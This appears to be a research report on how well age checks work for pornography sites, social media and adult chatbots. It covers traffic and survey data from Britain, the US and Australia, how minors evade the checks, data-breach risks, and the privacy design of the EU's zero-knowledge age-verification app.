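*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same changes in searches for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs. Searches are a reasonable guide to traffic, since they correlated strongly with estimated visits to both sites. But Pornhub's percentage drop can't be offset against XVideos's percentage rise, because the two sites started from different numbers of searches. Google locates searchers by their internet address, so a Texan using a VPN may be counted in another state. This probably makes Pornhub's losses look larger than they were.

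British visits to pornography sites also fell, by a third in the three months after the July deadline, according to Ofcom figures in PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026). TechNadu's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports that Pornhub had 1.5 million fewer British visitors in August 2025 than a year earlier. Over the same weeks, daily users of VPNs rose from about 650,000 to 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November.

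Ofcom also compared sites with and without checks, using traffic estimates for 58 services. The number of daily visitors fell sharply at the services that introduced checks. As a group, the 17 services that never did had broadly stable traffic, although ten of them grew, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000.

All this is strong evidence that a site loses visitors when it checks ages or blocks access. But traffic figures can't show how many of the lost visitors are children, adults who dislike the check, or people still watching through a VPN.

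### Less viewing overall

To measure total viewing, researchers have to follow people from site to site. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) did this in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* with browsing records from about 550,000 American adults who had let a market-research firm track their devices. The firm knew where these people lived, so using a VPN didn't hide which state they were in. The researchers compared people in states where Pornhub had closed with people in states where it was still open.

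For every 100 hours that panelists had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, so nothing changed;
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws;
- 10 disappeared.

Sites that never complied were therefore the largest gap in the laws. Even if no one had used a VPN, the laws would have left half of the original viewing unaffected.

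The VPN figure is inferred from the time people still spent on sites that were meant to be closed to them. The data also leave out private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. The 10% fall may not hold for viewing that the firm couldn't track.

Pornhub blocked every visitor in most of these states, including adults willing to show ID, so the study measures the effect of a closure more than that of an age check. A working age check would let those adults in, so it might reduce total viewing by less. A smaller drop wouldn't mean the check had failed, because the laws aim to stop children from watching pornography, which is lawful for adults.

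Many adults refuse age checks. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns against age-check laws, says that fewer than 5% of visitors to one platform, JustForFans, were willing to complete the check. It also cites French research in which only 1.7% of consumers went ahead, even when promised free content. These figures come from an opponent of the laws and may not be typical, but if they are roughly right, most of the traffic that a compliant site loses comes from adults.

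### Less viewing by children

The American studies don't measure children's viewing. Google doesn't publish searches by age, and the browsing panel contains only adults. Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence on whether children watched less. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, and teenagers may do the same. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, so some of the lost viewing could have been by children.

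The most direct evidence comes from Britain. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used software to track how 701 children aged 8 to 14 used their phones, tablets and computers for 28 days each. This was between October 2025 and March 2026, after the age-check duties had begun.

In those 28 days, 8% of the children opened a pornography site at least once. About half of them visited only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of all the children, visited at least one site without checks, where they most likely saw pornography. About 65% of visits lasted under ten seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left.

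Some of these children were clearly searching for a site that would let them in. One 14-year-old boy typed "video for age verification" into Google and then tried one site after another, most of them for less than a minute. The last page he visited had no age check, and he stayed there for a minute and 35 seconds.

Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds of tracking, the first of which took place before sites like Pornhub had to check age. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One boy used only Pornhub in the first round, for 26 minutes. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site with no age check.

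Ofcom left one child out of most of its totals because that child used these sites so much more than the rest. The child made 1,441 visits to seven sites for hentai (sexually explicit Japanese-style comics and animation), none of which had an age check. Including these visits would raise the share of the group's visits that went to sites without checks from 28% to about 47%. A small average can hide heavy use by a few children, and drawn or written fiction may attract some of them as much as video does.

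These results can't show whether children see less pornography than before. Ofcom doesn't compare the two rounds because it changed how it recruited and screened the children, and five children are too few to represent the country. The study also included no one aged 15 to 17, the group with the most reason to try to get past the checks. On iPhones, switching on a personal VPN turned off the tracker, so the data could miss some children who were evading the checks.

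Ofcom nevertheless concludes that good age checks are "helping to prevent children from accessing pornography online". This is plausible for individual sites, given the very short visits and the fall at Pornhub. But Ofcom also says the checks are not yet effective for children's viewing as a whole, because users move to sites without them.

### Fines and the long tail

By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services. Of those services, 73% then added age checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had also fined seven providers, which together ran 24 sites. The fines ranged from £50,000 to £1.35 million and totalled about £4.4 million.

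Investigations clearly work on many of the sites they reach, but the 88 are fewer than one in 200 of the around 20,000 pornography services that Ofcom estimates people in Britain visit. Concentrating on the biggest sites has a limited effect, because the top 100 receive only a little over a fifth of all visitors to adult sites.

Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with age checks has fallen steadily as sites without them have become more popular. A regulator can therefore win most of its cases without stopping this decline if new sites grow faster than it can investigate them.

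XVideos and XNXX operated in the United States without age checks, and largely without legal trouble, until at least the end of 2024, two years after Louisiana's age-check law took effect. Florida has since sued them.

### Do checks reward the least careful sites?

The adult industry argues that these laws punish the companies that obey them, because sites that check ages lose visitors and advertising income to competitors that ignore the law. The Free Speech Coalition says that minors' access to adult content "has not been meaningfully impacted". A group of British and Irish legal academics warned Ofcom that people who move to non-compliant sites may come across pirated or illegal material.

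The evidence supports the first part of this argument. Searches for XVideos rose by almost half as searches for Pornhub fell, and traffic to some British sites that didn't check age more than doubled. The claim that users end up in darker corners of the internet has less support. Brown and colleagues found almost no movement to obscure sites outside the top 25. Nearly all the viewing that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the most visited adult sites in the country. Both sites were familiar and were ignoring the law, so viewers had little reason to look further. If the two sites had complied, more viewers might have gone to obscure ones.

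Ofcom replies that it prioritises sites that are growing because they have no checks, and that it considers how much a company gained from breaking the law when it sets a fine. If it acts quickly, companies gain only a brief advantage from ignoring the law. Ofcom also wants help from search engines, app stores and operating systems.

Search engines are an obvious place to start, since 62% of children who visited pornography sites had reached one directly from a search at least once. In May 2026, a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. In a similar test of Bing in June, the share was 54%. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

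Some supporters and opponents of the laws want more age checks to happen on phones and computers. EPPC (2025), a conservative American think tank, wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to tell websites whether a device's user is an adult, as one layer of a wider system. The pornography industry prefers age checks on the device to checks on each site. Users would generally have to identify themselves only once, according to The 19th (2025), and wouldn't have to give a pornography site their ID.

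An age signal from the device would still work over a VPN, as Brown and colleagues note, but it wouldn't stop people from moving to sites that ignore it. The content filters already built into phones and tablets can block those sites without the owners' cooperation, but only if someone has switched the filter on and it recognizes the site. Apple introduced age checks for iPhone and iPad users in Britain in March 2026, just as Ofcom's tracking study was ending, so the study can't show whether they helped.

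### From video sites to chatbots

Some of these laws are poorly suited to chatbots. The Texas definition covers material that "describes" sexual acts, so written erotica can count, whereas British law exempts text. But the Texas law applies only if more than a third of a site's material is sexual. That share is easier to estimate for a library of videos than for a chatbot, which writes scenes on request and usually shows them to one person. A general assistant with an adult mode would probably stay far below a third. This is one reason the newer chatbot laws regulate what the product can do instead of how much of its content is sexual.

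The timing of the age check also matters. Ofcom advises pornography sites to show nothing until the visitor has passed it. Some sites let people browse harmless pictures first, and children's visits to them lasted about twice as long as visits to sites that checked age immediately. Ofcom warns that checking later is riskier because everything shown before the check has to be free of pornography. A roleplay service can likewise check everyone at sign-up or wait until a story turns sexual. If it waits, its software has to recognize that moment in every conversation.

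Chatbot companies can deal with VPNs more easily than lawmakers can. A VPN helps users avoid an age check only if the rules are looser somewhere else. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites through VPNs and found that only two required an age check regardless of the visitor's apparent location, and only one blocked the VPNs. A company that applies one policy worldwide, as OpenAI does with its teen version, gives users no reason to fake their location.

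Displacement may also work differently for chatbots, because a companion that remembers months of conversation is harder to replace than a free video site. Adults who already have one may accept an age check that they would refuse on a video site. New users have no such tie and may choose whichever app has the lightest checks. If so, an established service that adds an age check would lose few of its current adult customers but many of its future ones.

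Small chatbot services also depend more on other companies. The big video sites are free and funded largely by advertising, so they don't need viewers' card details. A chatbot service has to pay for computing every time its chatbot replies, and many services charge a subscription to cover this. Some also rent their model from a larger firm. A payment company or model supplier could require age checks in its contract and cut off any service that refused, wherever the owner lived. That could reach dozens of small services much faster than separate investigations, if the suppliers were willing or the law obliged them.

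This pressure has limits. A service that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines has no model supplier to cut it off, and it may accept cryptocurrency. When the model runs on the user's own computer, there is no service to investigate. A folder of saved pornographic videos is roughly equivalent, except that the model can keep writing new scenes.

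## How do minors get past age checks?

Most minors who get past an age check seem to do it by typing a false birth date, using an older person's account, or not being asked for proof, rather than by defeating any technology. The largest recent test is in Australia, which barred under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025. Three months later, half of the children who still had an account said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

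### Australia's under-16 restriction

The Australian law requires platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but it doesn't penalise children or parents. Platforms removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026 and another 310,000 by early March, according to Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*. Meta alone removed 1,536,000 from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

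These totals count accounts, and one child may have several or open a new one. The regulator therefore surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About a quarter of the children who had held an account no longer had one. But the share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, probably because many children watch without logging in or borrow someone else's account.

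Independent researchers also found that most teenagers were still on the platforms. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents. Three months after the law took effect, 86% of those aged 12 to 13 and 89% of those aged 14 to 15 had used a restricted platform in the past week. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a smaller study from July 2026, in which 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created at least one account, and only 60 had ever been asked to verify their age.

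Barnes and colleagues also tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. They estimated a difference in daily use of about 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −92 to +83, so the estimate is almost uninformative. The simple before-and-after figures are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

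*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nine of ten platforms never asked for proof of age when testers who had helped design Australia's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a stated age of 16. Many platforms had barely begun to enforce the ban, so it is too early to conclude that "a simple ban is ineffective", as cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward did from a study of early evidence and similar studies (quoted in Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence*).

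The regulator also blames the platforms. In March 2026 it said it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. Some platforms had encouraged children who had already given an age under 16 to attempt an age check. Some also let children repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). By the end of July the regulator was still investigating, and the government planned to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

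Australian children who already had accounts generally kept them until the platform acted. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it gave everyone the adult rules and tightened them for suspected minors, but not if it kept its adult mode locked until users proved their age.

### False birth dates

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it, and let them choose more than one reason. In Britain, Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, a report from a charity that advises families on online safety, covers age checks on many kinds of service. The charity surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. About a third of the children admitted getting past an age check within a two-month period, according to Fortune (2026). The table also uses the British figures for VPNs and borrowed IDs from a summary of the survey by the website StartupNiti.

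| Reason or method | Australia: share of children aged 10–15 who still had an account | Britain: share of all children aged 9–16 surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform had not yet asked for proof | 50.2% | – |
| False birth date or age | 37.1% | 13% |
| Age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | – |
| Someone else's login | – | 9% |
| Someone else's device | – | 8% |
| Another trick, such as makeup or someone else's ID | 12.0% | 6% (ID only) |
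| Parent's help | 10.9% | – |
| New account after removal | 8.5% | – |
| VPN | 7.4% | 7% |

The British percentages are lower partly because they include children who never tried to get past a check. In both countries, giving a false age was the most common method children used to get in.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents the age-check industry, argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a false birth date is not a failure of age assurance. This is a fair defense of face and document checks, which are designed to replace the typed birth date. But a company that relies on typed birth dates still admits children who enter a false one.

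Little is known about how minors get past the checks on companion chatbots. Common Sense Media's tests of companion apps and the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT show that lying about age can work, but they don't measure how many children do it. There seems to be no survey of how young users get into companion apps.

### Borrowed accounts, documents and faces

Stronger checks prevent minors from getting through just by lying about their age, so they have to rely on someone older, with or without that person's knowledge. Younger children do this more. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 29% of 12- and 13-year-olds still using restricted platforms had used someone else's account, compared with 9% of 14- and 15-year-olds. The older group more often had their own accounts.

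Borrowed accounts are a particular problem for chatbots. Once an adult unlocks the permissive version on a family tablet, any child who picks up the tablet can use that version without an age check.

Some children try to look older. One mother told Internet Matters that an age check judged her son to be 15 after he drew on a moustache. That estimate might get him onto a social media platform, but not into an adult service that requires ID from anyone who looks under 25. A borrowed license would be more likely to work there.

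### Parents who help

According to StartupNiti's summary of the British survey, 17% of parents said they had helped their child get past an age check, another 9% had allowed or ignored it, and 84% supported age checks for pornography. A parent who helps a 12-year-old join a group chat may well refuse to unlock a sexual chatbot. But parents can only make that distinction if they know what the product does, and an app full of cartoon characters may look harmless.

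Restrictions can also leave parents less aware of their children's social media use. Among Australian children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% three months later. eSafety found this change only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. The survey can't establish why, but some children may have started hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed the ban had worked.

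### VPNs and unchecked services

Few children report using VPNs. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 2% to 3% of the under-16s who still used restricted platforms said they used one. Total VPN use in Britain rose after pornography sites began checking ages, but *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) reports no evidence that children were turning to VPNs to avoid the checks. Adults may therefore account for most of the rise.

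Children's use of VPNs could still grow if platforms closed the simpler routes. eSafety suggests that Australian children have had little need for workarounds because keeping an account is so easy.

A minor can also switch to a service that doesn't check ages. After the Australian law took effect, the share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator didn't treat as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The share using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. The survey had no comparison group, so some of this growth might have happened without the law.

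Children don't seem to have moved to AI companions. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used chatbots, assistants or companions. Barnes and colleagues found that 23% to 40% of teenagers, depending on age group, said they were spending less time with AI companions since the law, while 8% to 12% said they were spending more.

But moving from social media to a chatbot is different from moving between chatbots, because a teenager who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends still there. A new user looking for romantic roleplay needs nobody else on the app. Pornography may be a better guide than social media. In Ofcom's tracking study, half of the children who opened a pornography site reached at least one without an age check.

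### What accuracy figures leave out

When a vendor reports that its software wrongly accepts 2% of 17-year-olds, that figure doesn't count minors who get through by using someone else's face or account, or by trying repeatedly. It also leaves out anyone the company never checks.

The 2% figure also applies only to a particular age limit and threshold. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that the research firm Pureprofile found only 31% of Australian children had ever had a face scan for age, and close to half of those said it had passed them as over 16. They needn't have tricked the software to produce a rate so far above 2%, since face software also passed most 15-year-olds in the Australian government's trial, which used a limit of 16 and no buffer. An adults-only chatbot with a threshold of 25 would pass far fewer minors.

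### How small leaks add up

A simple model shows how much the other routes matter. Let *f* be the share of minors who try to get in and pass the check by mistake. Let *b* be the share of the rest who then find another way in, such as a borrowed license or a parent's account. The total share admitted is:

Share admitted = f + (1 − f) × b

If *f* is 2%, close to the rate for the best face software at a threshold of 25, and *b* is 10%, the share admitted is 2% + 98% × 10%, or 11.8%.

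The table shows the results for other values of *b* and compares halving the software's errors with halving the use of other routes.

| Minors who find another way in (b) | Admitted with f = 2% | Admitted if f falls to 1% | Admitted if b is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 26.5% |

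Suppose face software wrongly passes 2% of minors. Halving that rate would help as much as halving the share of rejected minors who find another way in if that share were also 2%. Above 2%, halving the share who find another way in helps more. If it is 25%, even perfect face software would lower the total share of minors who get in only from 26.5% to 25%.

No one has measured *b* for a chatbot, but the British survey allows a rough guess. In that survey, 9% of children had used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device and 6% someone else's ID, all of which would still work against a strong check. The combined share would be between 9%, if these groups overlapped completely, and 23%, if they didn't overlap at all. With *f* at 2%, between 11% and 25% of minors would get in. The real share could be higher, because the survey included many children who never tried to get past a check, or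 lower, because a borrowed login is harder to find for a sexual chatbot than for a social network.

The model assumes that every minor faces a check. If the company checks only half of them and gives the others the adult version, the 11.8% in the example becomes 56%. The share of minors checked therefore matters even more than *b*, and the Australian platforms did worst on it.

If *b* also includes minors who find a similar chatbot elsewhere, the formula gives the share who reach mature roleplay anywhere. This number matters more for children's safety, though a company controls only the part that involves its own product.

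### Do imperfect gates still help?

The Australian government has defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, iTnews reports in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Some teenagers drink anyway, but few people conclude that shops should sell alcohol to 12-year-olds. By the same reasoning, an age gate could be worthwhile if it protected young children, casual users and people who would otherwise find mature content by accident.

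Turvey, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Young People's Perspectives on Age Verification for Online Pornography in Australia*, surveyed 794 people aged 15 to 29 in the state of Victoria. The median age at which they first saw pornography was 11 by accident and 13 deliberately. Even an age check that any determined 13-year-old could get past might therefore delay many children's first exposure by about two years. These ages are approximate because respondents were recalling their childhoods and were recruited mostly through social media advertisements.

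In roleplay, children can be exposed to sexual content by accident when an innocent story gradually turns sexual. A child who isn't looking for this has no reason to evade an age check, so keeping her in the restricted version could help her even if the check is weak. Internet Matters reports that 54% of children in the British survey said the content they had seen recently was more child-friendly. This is encouraging, but it reflects only the children's impressions.

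There is less evidence about younger children. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the Australian law may work best for those under 8, who haven't yet formed the habit, but nobody has tested this. Weaker social pressure could also help them as they grow up. Before the law, 85.1% of children agreed that most kids their age used social media, and three months later 74.0% did.

The minors most determined to get past age checks may also be the ones at greatest risk. In a survey by Turvey and colleagues, only 43% of people who watched pornography daily or almost daily supported age checks for it, compared with 78% of those who hadn't watched any in the past year or ever. The survey measured opinion, but it suggests that heavy users have the strongest motive to get round a check. A teenager who depends on a companion chatbot for comfort probably has a strong motive too. No study seems to have tested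 whether lonely or distressed teenagers evade checks more often.

An age check can reduce harm by less than it reduces the number of minors using a chatbot, if the minors who get past it are the ones most at risk. Suppose 1,000 minors want to use a permissive chatbot. Of these, 900 are casual users and 100 are determined ones, who each face ten times the risk of harm. If an age check stops 90% of the casual users but only 30% of the determined ones, the number of minors using the chatbot falls by 84%, from 1,000 to 160, but the expected harm falls by only 58%.

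Minors who get past an age check may also be worse off than before. LifeLab, a health education program at the University of Southampton, argues that a company may cut back its protections for young people because it assumes they have left. It also argues that a poorly enforced age limit does the most harm to those without engaged parents. These are arguments rather than measured effects, but they apply directly to a product with two versions. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult loses the teen version's break reminders and parental alerts. She would have crisis protections and limits on emotional dependence only if the company also built them into the adult version.

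## What do age checks cost in privacy and exclusion?

Keeping more minors from getting past age checks requires stronger proof of age from more people, most of them adults. The checks can create records that later leak, and they shut out adults who can't or won't complete them. Newer designs let adults prove their age without telling the chatbot company who they are, but European governments were still piloting the most advanced of these in late 2026. None of these designs protects users' conversations with the chatbot.

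### What each check creates

A typed birth date adds only one line to an account, but a face check creates a photograph or short video, which often goes to an outside firm. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) describes a process in which the software deletes the image as soon as it has reported a result. Most of the 13 firms in that part of the Australian trial kept no facial data, and two could analyze the face on the user's own device.

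A document check creates far more personal data. The company needs only the birth date, but a photograph of a driver's license also shows a name, a home address, a license number and a face. A stricter check adds a selfie. Persona, which checks ages for ChatGPT, keeps these images for up to seven days. Fortune (2026) reports the same limit for a brief test of Persona by Discord, a chat platform.

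Age inference doesn't require a photograph, but the company has to keep analyzing how people use the service. On a roleplay app, that can mean searching sexual or emotional conversations for signs of age. The company usually stores those conversations anyway, so the added loss of privacy comes from using them for a new purpose.

The time limit on keeping documents determines how much a thief can take at once. If a service checks 1,000 documents a day and deletes them after a week, a single break-in exposes about 7,000 people. If it keeps them for a year, the number is 365,000.

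### Stolen identity documents

In September 2025, hackers obtained images of government IDs belonging to roughly 70,000 Discord users. Discord said the hackers had broken into a vendor's customer support system, where staff used the images to review appeals about age. So even a company that deletes every selfie it uses to check age can accumulate images of IDs from users who appeal the result.

A much larger theft came to light a year later. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported on September 1 that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses. Krebs found his own license among them and traced the scan to the day he rented a car from Hertz. Another man's scan matched a trip on which he had shown his license at a marijuana dispensary.

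The scans were traced to IDScan, a firm that checks IDs for many businesses. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the firm confirmed a breach in a notice dated September 4 but didn't say how many people were affected. The sellers claim to have 153 million scans, which is plausible because a blank search of their service returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each.

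The scans that Krebs traced came from in-person checks rather than an online age gate, but the theft still shows a limit to deleting scans promptly. The sellers said they had been copying new records for over a year, and their total grew by nearly 400,000 in a day. Deleting each scan after a week does little against a thief who has ongoing access to the system, because the thief can copy it on the first day.

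### Why roleplay makes a leak worse

Companion apps have a poor record of protecting conversations. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposed the intimate messages of more than 400,000 users. The developer had left a server open to anyone who found it. Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances* reports that 43 million messages and 600,000 media files were exposed.

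Two similar leaks followed in the spring of 2026. In March, the companion platform Cuties AI leaked 144,000 email addresses and the prompts people had written to generate sexual images, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach*. In April, someone posted on a dark web forum a database from MyLovely.AI, an "AI girlfriend" app with 106,362 registered users. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that the database linked explicit prompts to the email addresses of the people who wrote them.

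General chat apps leak too. Chat & Ask AI, which passes users' questions to models from several large companies, left a database exposed. The researcher who found it counted 300 million messages from over 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly.

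Even without a leak, a platform's operator may be reading users' conversations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) visited Noé Campo, who built the companion platform Seewa AI in three weeks. Users read on the site that all conversations were encrypted, but Campo could open every conversation and the photos people had uploaded.

Accounts of these leaks mention email addresses, prompts and payment logs, but not identity documents. An age check could add those documents to the data that leaks. Suppose a married teacher uses a companion app under a throwaway email address. If her chats leak, a stranger may never work out who wrote them. If her driver's license leaks with them, the stranger has her name and address and can blackmail her.

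Giving the license to a separate firm reduces this danger but may not remove it. If both companies file her records under the same reference number, anyone who obtains both sets can match them. It is safest if the chatbot company receives only a yes or no and both companies delete the shared number.

### Keeping records just in case

Some age-check firms have prepared to keep more data than a check needs. According to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*, the Australian trial's preliminary findings described providers building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how someone had proved their age. No specific guidance required this, but the providers were trying to anticipate what regulators would eventually want.

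According to the same findings, firms in the trial generally had a strong understanding of how to handle personal information, so this isn't evidence of carelessness across the industry. It does suggest that a law needs to specify what companies must not keep, as New York's does by requiring them to delete the information immediately. Regulators still need a way to audit the checks, so a company could keep the date, method and result of each one without keeping the image of the person's face or license.

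### Moving the check to the phone, or to someone else

If the software estimates a user's age on her own phone, the photograph never has to leave it. The company then keeps no central collection of faces that could be stolen, and even a long breach of its systems would not expose any.

Checking age on the user's own phone can improve privacy but weaken the check, because the user controls the phone. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, which lists the risks in the European Union's age-check app, warns that if the phone alone checks a passport, the phone's owner can manipulate the process, and nobody else has independent evidence that the check took place. The Commission therefore tells governments not to rely on that method when they launch the app.

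Alternatively, a trusted third party could check the user's age and issue a token, a signed digital message that states only that the holder is over 18. A bank could do this, since it already knows its customers' ages. But if the chatbot company contacts the bank directly, the bank learns that its customer uses an erotic roleplay app.

France's rule for pornography sites addresses that problem with "double anonymity", which hides the visitor's identity from the site and the site's identity from the firm checking her age. A simple system that meets both conditions would work like this:

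1. The site gives the visitor's phone a long random number.
2. The phone sends the number to her bank, without the site's name.
3. The bank signs a message containing the number and the words "over 18".
4. The phone passes the message to the site, which checks the signature and the number.

The bank has her name and the site has a record of what she watches, but neither has both unless they compare records. If both keep the random number, a court order, a dishonest employee or two separate thefts could link her name to her visit. The bank can also tell that she proved her age to some service at 11 p.m.

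### How the EU app works

The European Commission's app meets the same two conditions and adds a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For a woman who wants to unlock a roleplay app, the process has five steps:

1. She proves her age once to an issuer that her government has approved, such as a bank, a post office or a digital ID provider. She can use a national digital ID, or scan her passport's chip and match her face to the photo.
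2. The issuer sends her phone a batch of about 30 signed proofs, each stating only that the holder is over 18. They last up to three months.
3. The roleplay service asks for proof and includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can record her answer and use it again.
4. Her phone displays the name of the service, and she approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
5. The phone sends its answer. The service checks it against an EU list of approved issuers, without contacting the issuer.

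The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof. An issuer's signature is a unique string of data, so two websites that received the same one would know they had the same visitor, and an issuer that had kept a copy could name her. To prevent this, the phone keeps the signature to itself and sends the result of a calculation that only a phone with a valid signature could complete. The service can verify the result but can't recover the signature from it, and nothing in two results shows that they came from the same phone.

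Some phones can't do this calculation, so they send the signed proof itself and delete it after one use. Services must accept this fallback, which reveals the issuer and therefore usually the user's country. An issuer that broke the rules by secretly keeping copies could also identify the user with the service's help.

A perfect zero-knowledge proof keeps a user's passport out of the roleplay company's files, but it covers only the age check. If she signs in with her work email and pays with her credit card, the company still knows whose conversations it is storing.

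| Design | What the chatbot company learns | What the checker learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after the check | Usually an age or birth date | Face or document, for a short time | A thief can copy images before deletion |
| Check on the user's device | The result | Nothing, if no data leaves the device | The user can tamper with the check |
| Double anonymity | Over 18 or not | The user's identity, but not the site | The two parties may be able to match records |
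| Zero-knowledge proof | Over 18 or not | The user's identity, at enrollment only | An adult can still help a minor |

### Can people share the proofs?

An adult can't easily sell proofs of age from a distance. By default, the EU app checks that the phone is near the browser requesting proof, so a minor shouldn't be able to pass by sending a stranger a photo of the code on their screen. The Commission also wants issuers to limit how many batches of proofs one person can get.

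Someone in the same room can still help a minor pass an age check. An older brother can approve a request for his sister in a few seconds. He can also enroll in his own name on her phone, which lets her pass checks by herself for up to three months. The Commission accepts this risk because preventing it would mean scanning the user's face at every check, which it considers a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

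Zero-knowledge proofs also make credential sharing harder to notice. If a service can't link two uses of the same credential, it can't tell that one man's credential has opened accounts for six teenagers. The limits on issuing proofs therefore have to restrain sharing instead. For an adults-only chatbot, the app is likely to be good at stopping forgery and organized resale, but no better than other checks at stopping relatives from helping a minor get in.

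### Where the app stands

Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting the EU's age-verification system. According to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026), the Commission expects it to be available across the EU by the end of 2026. In November, the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* added instructions for testing websites with the Danish and French versions. Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity* reports that Denmark had already released AltID, a digital wallet that can prove the holder's age with a zero-knowledge proof.

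The app could soon matter for chatbots. In September, the Commission proposed the Kids Act, which would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, according to Burt (2026) in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*. The European Parliament and member states still have to approve it.

Within hours of the April launch, the security expert Paul Moore said he had broken into the demonstration app in less than two minutes and that it left sensitive data unprotected on the phone, heise online's *EU age verification app* reports. The Commission now describes its software as a reference version that isn't ready for public use. Each country has to add protections such as tamper detection and a proper face-matching service, and the Commission's own risk ratings assume that every country has done so. The system's actual security will therefore vary by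 country.

### Objections and replies

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the tool's specifications recommended zero-knowledge proofs without requiring them. That criticism is now partly out of date, because the European Commission made these proofs the mandatory method in August 2026, though it kept the fallback for phones that can't produce them.

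EDRi's other points still apply. The specifications don't require issuers to keep permanent records, but EDRi wants a ban. The same organization can supply both the proofs and the app, which makes it easier for that organization to observe how people use them. Part of the code on Danish users' phones is secret, so outsiders can't check what it does.

The group worries more about what governments will do once the system exists. It reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to give their legal identity to use social media, and Austria is considering the same for video sites. In TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, the cryptographer Bart Preneel says governments could end up able "to unmask people who criticize them anonymously".

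The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, replies that the proof stays on the user's device, that there is no central database and that nobody has to use this particular app. These are good answers to the fear of a single register of everyone's visits, but they don't address what a future government might change. In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, Bellovin (2025) considers the cryptography fairly straightforward but calls the legal, economic and social obstacles formidable and possibly insurmountable in some countries.

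### Age signals from phones and app stores

A phone's operating system or app store can also send an app its user's age bracket, as is expected for most chatbot apps under California's SB 1119. The chatbot company then doesn't need to see the user's face or a document.

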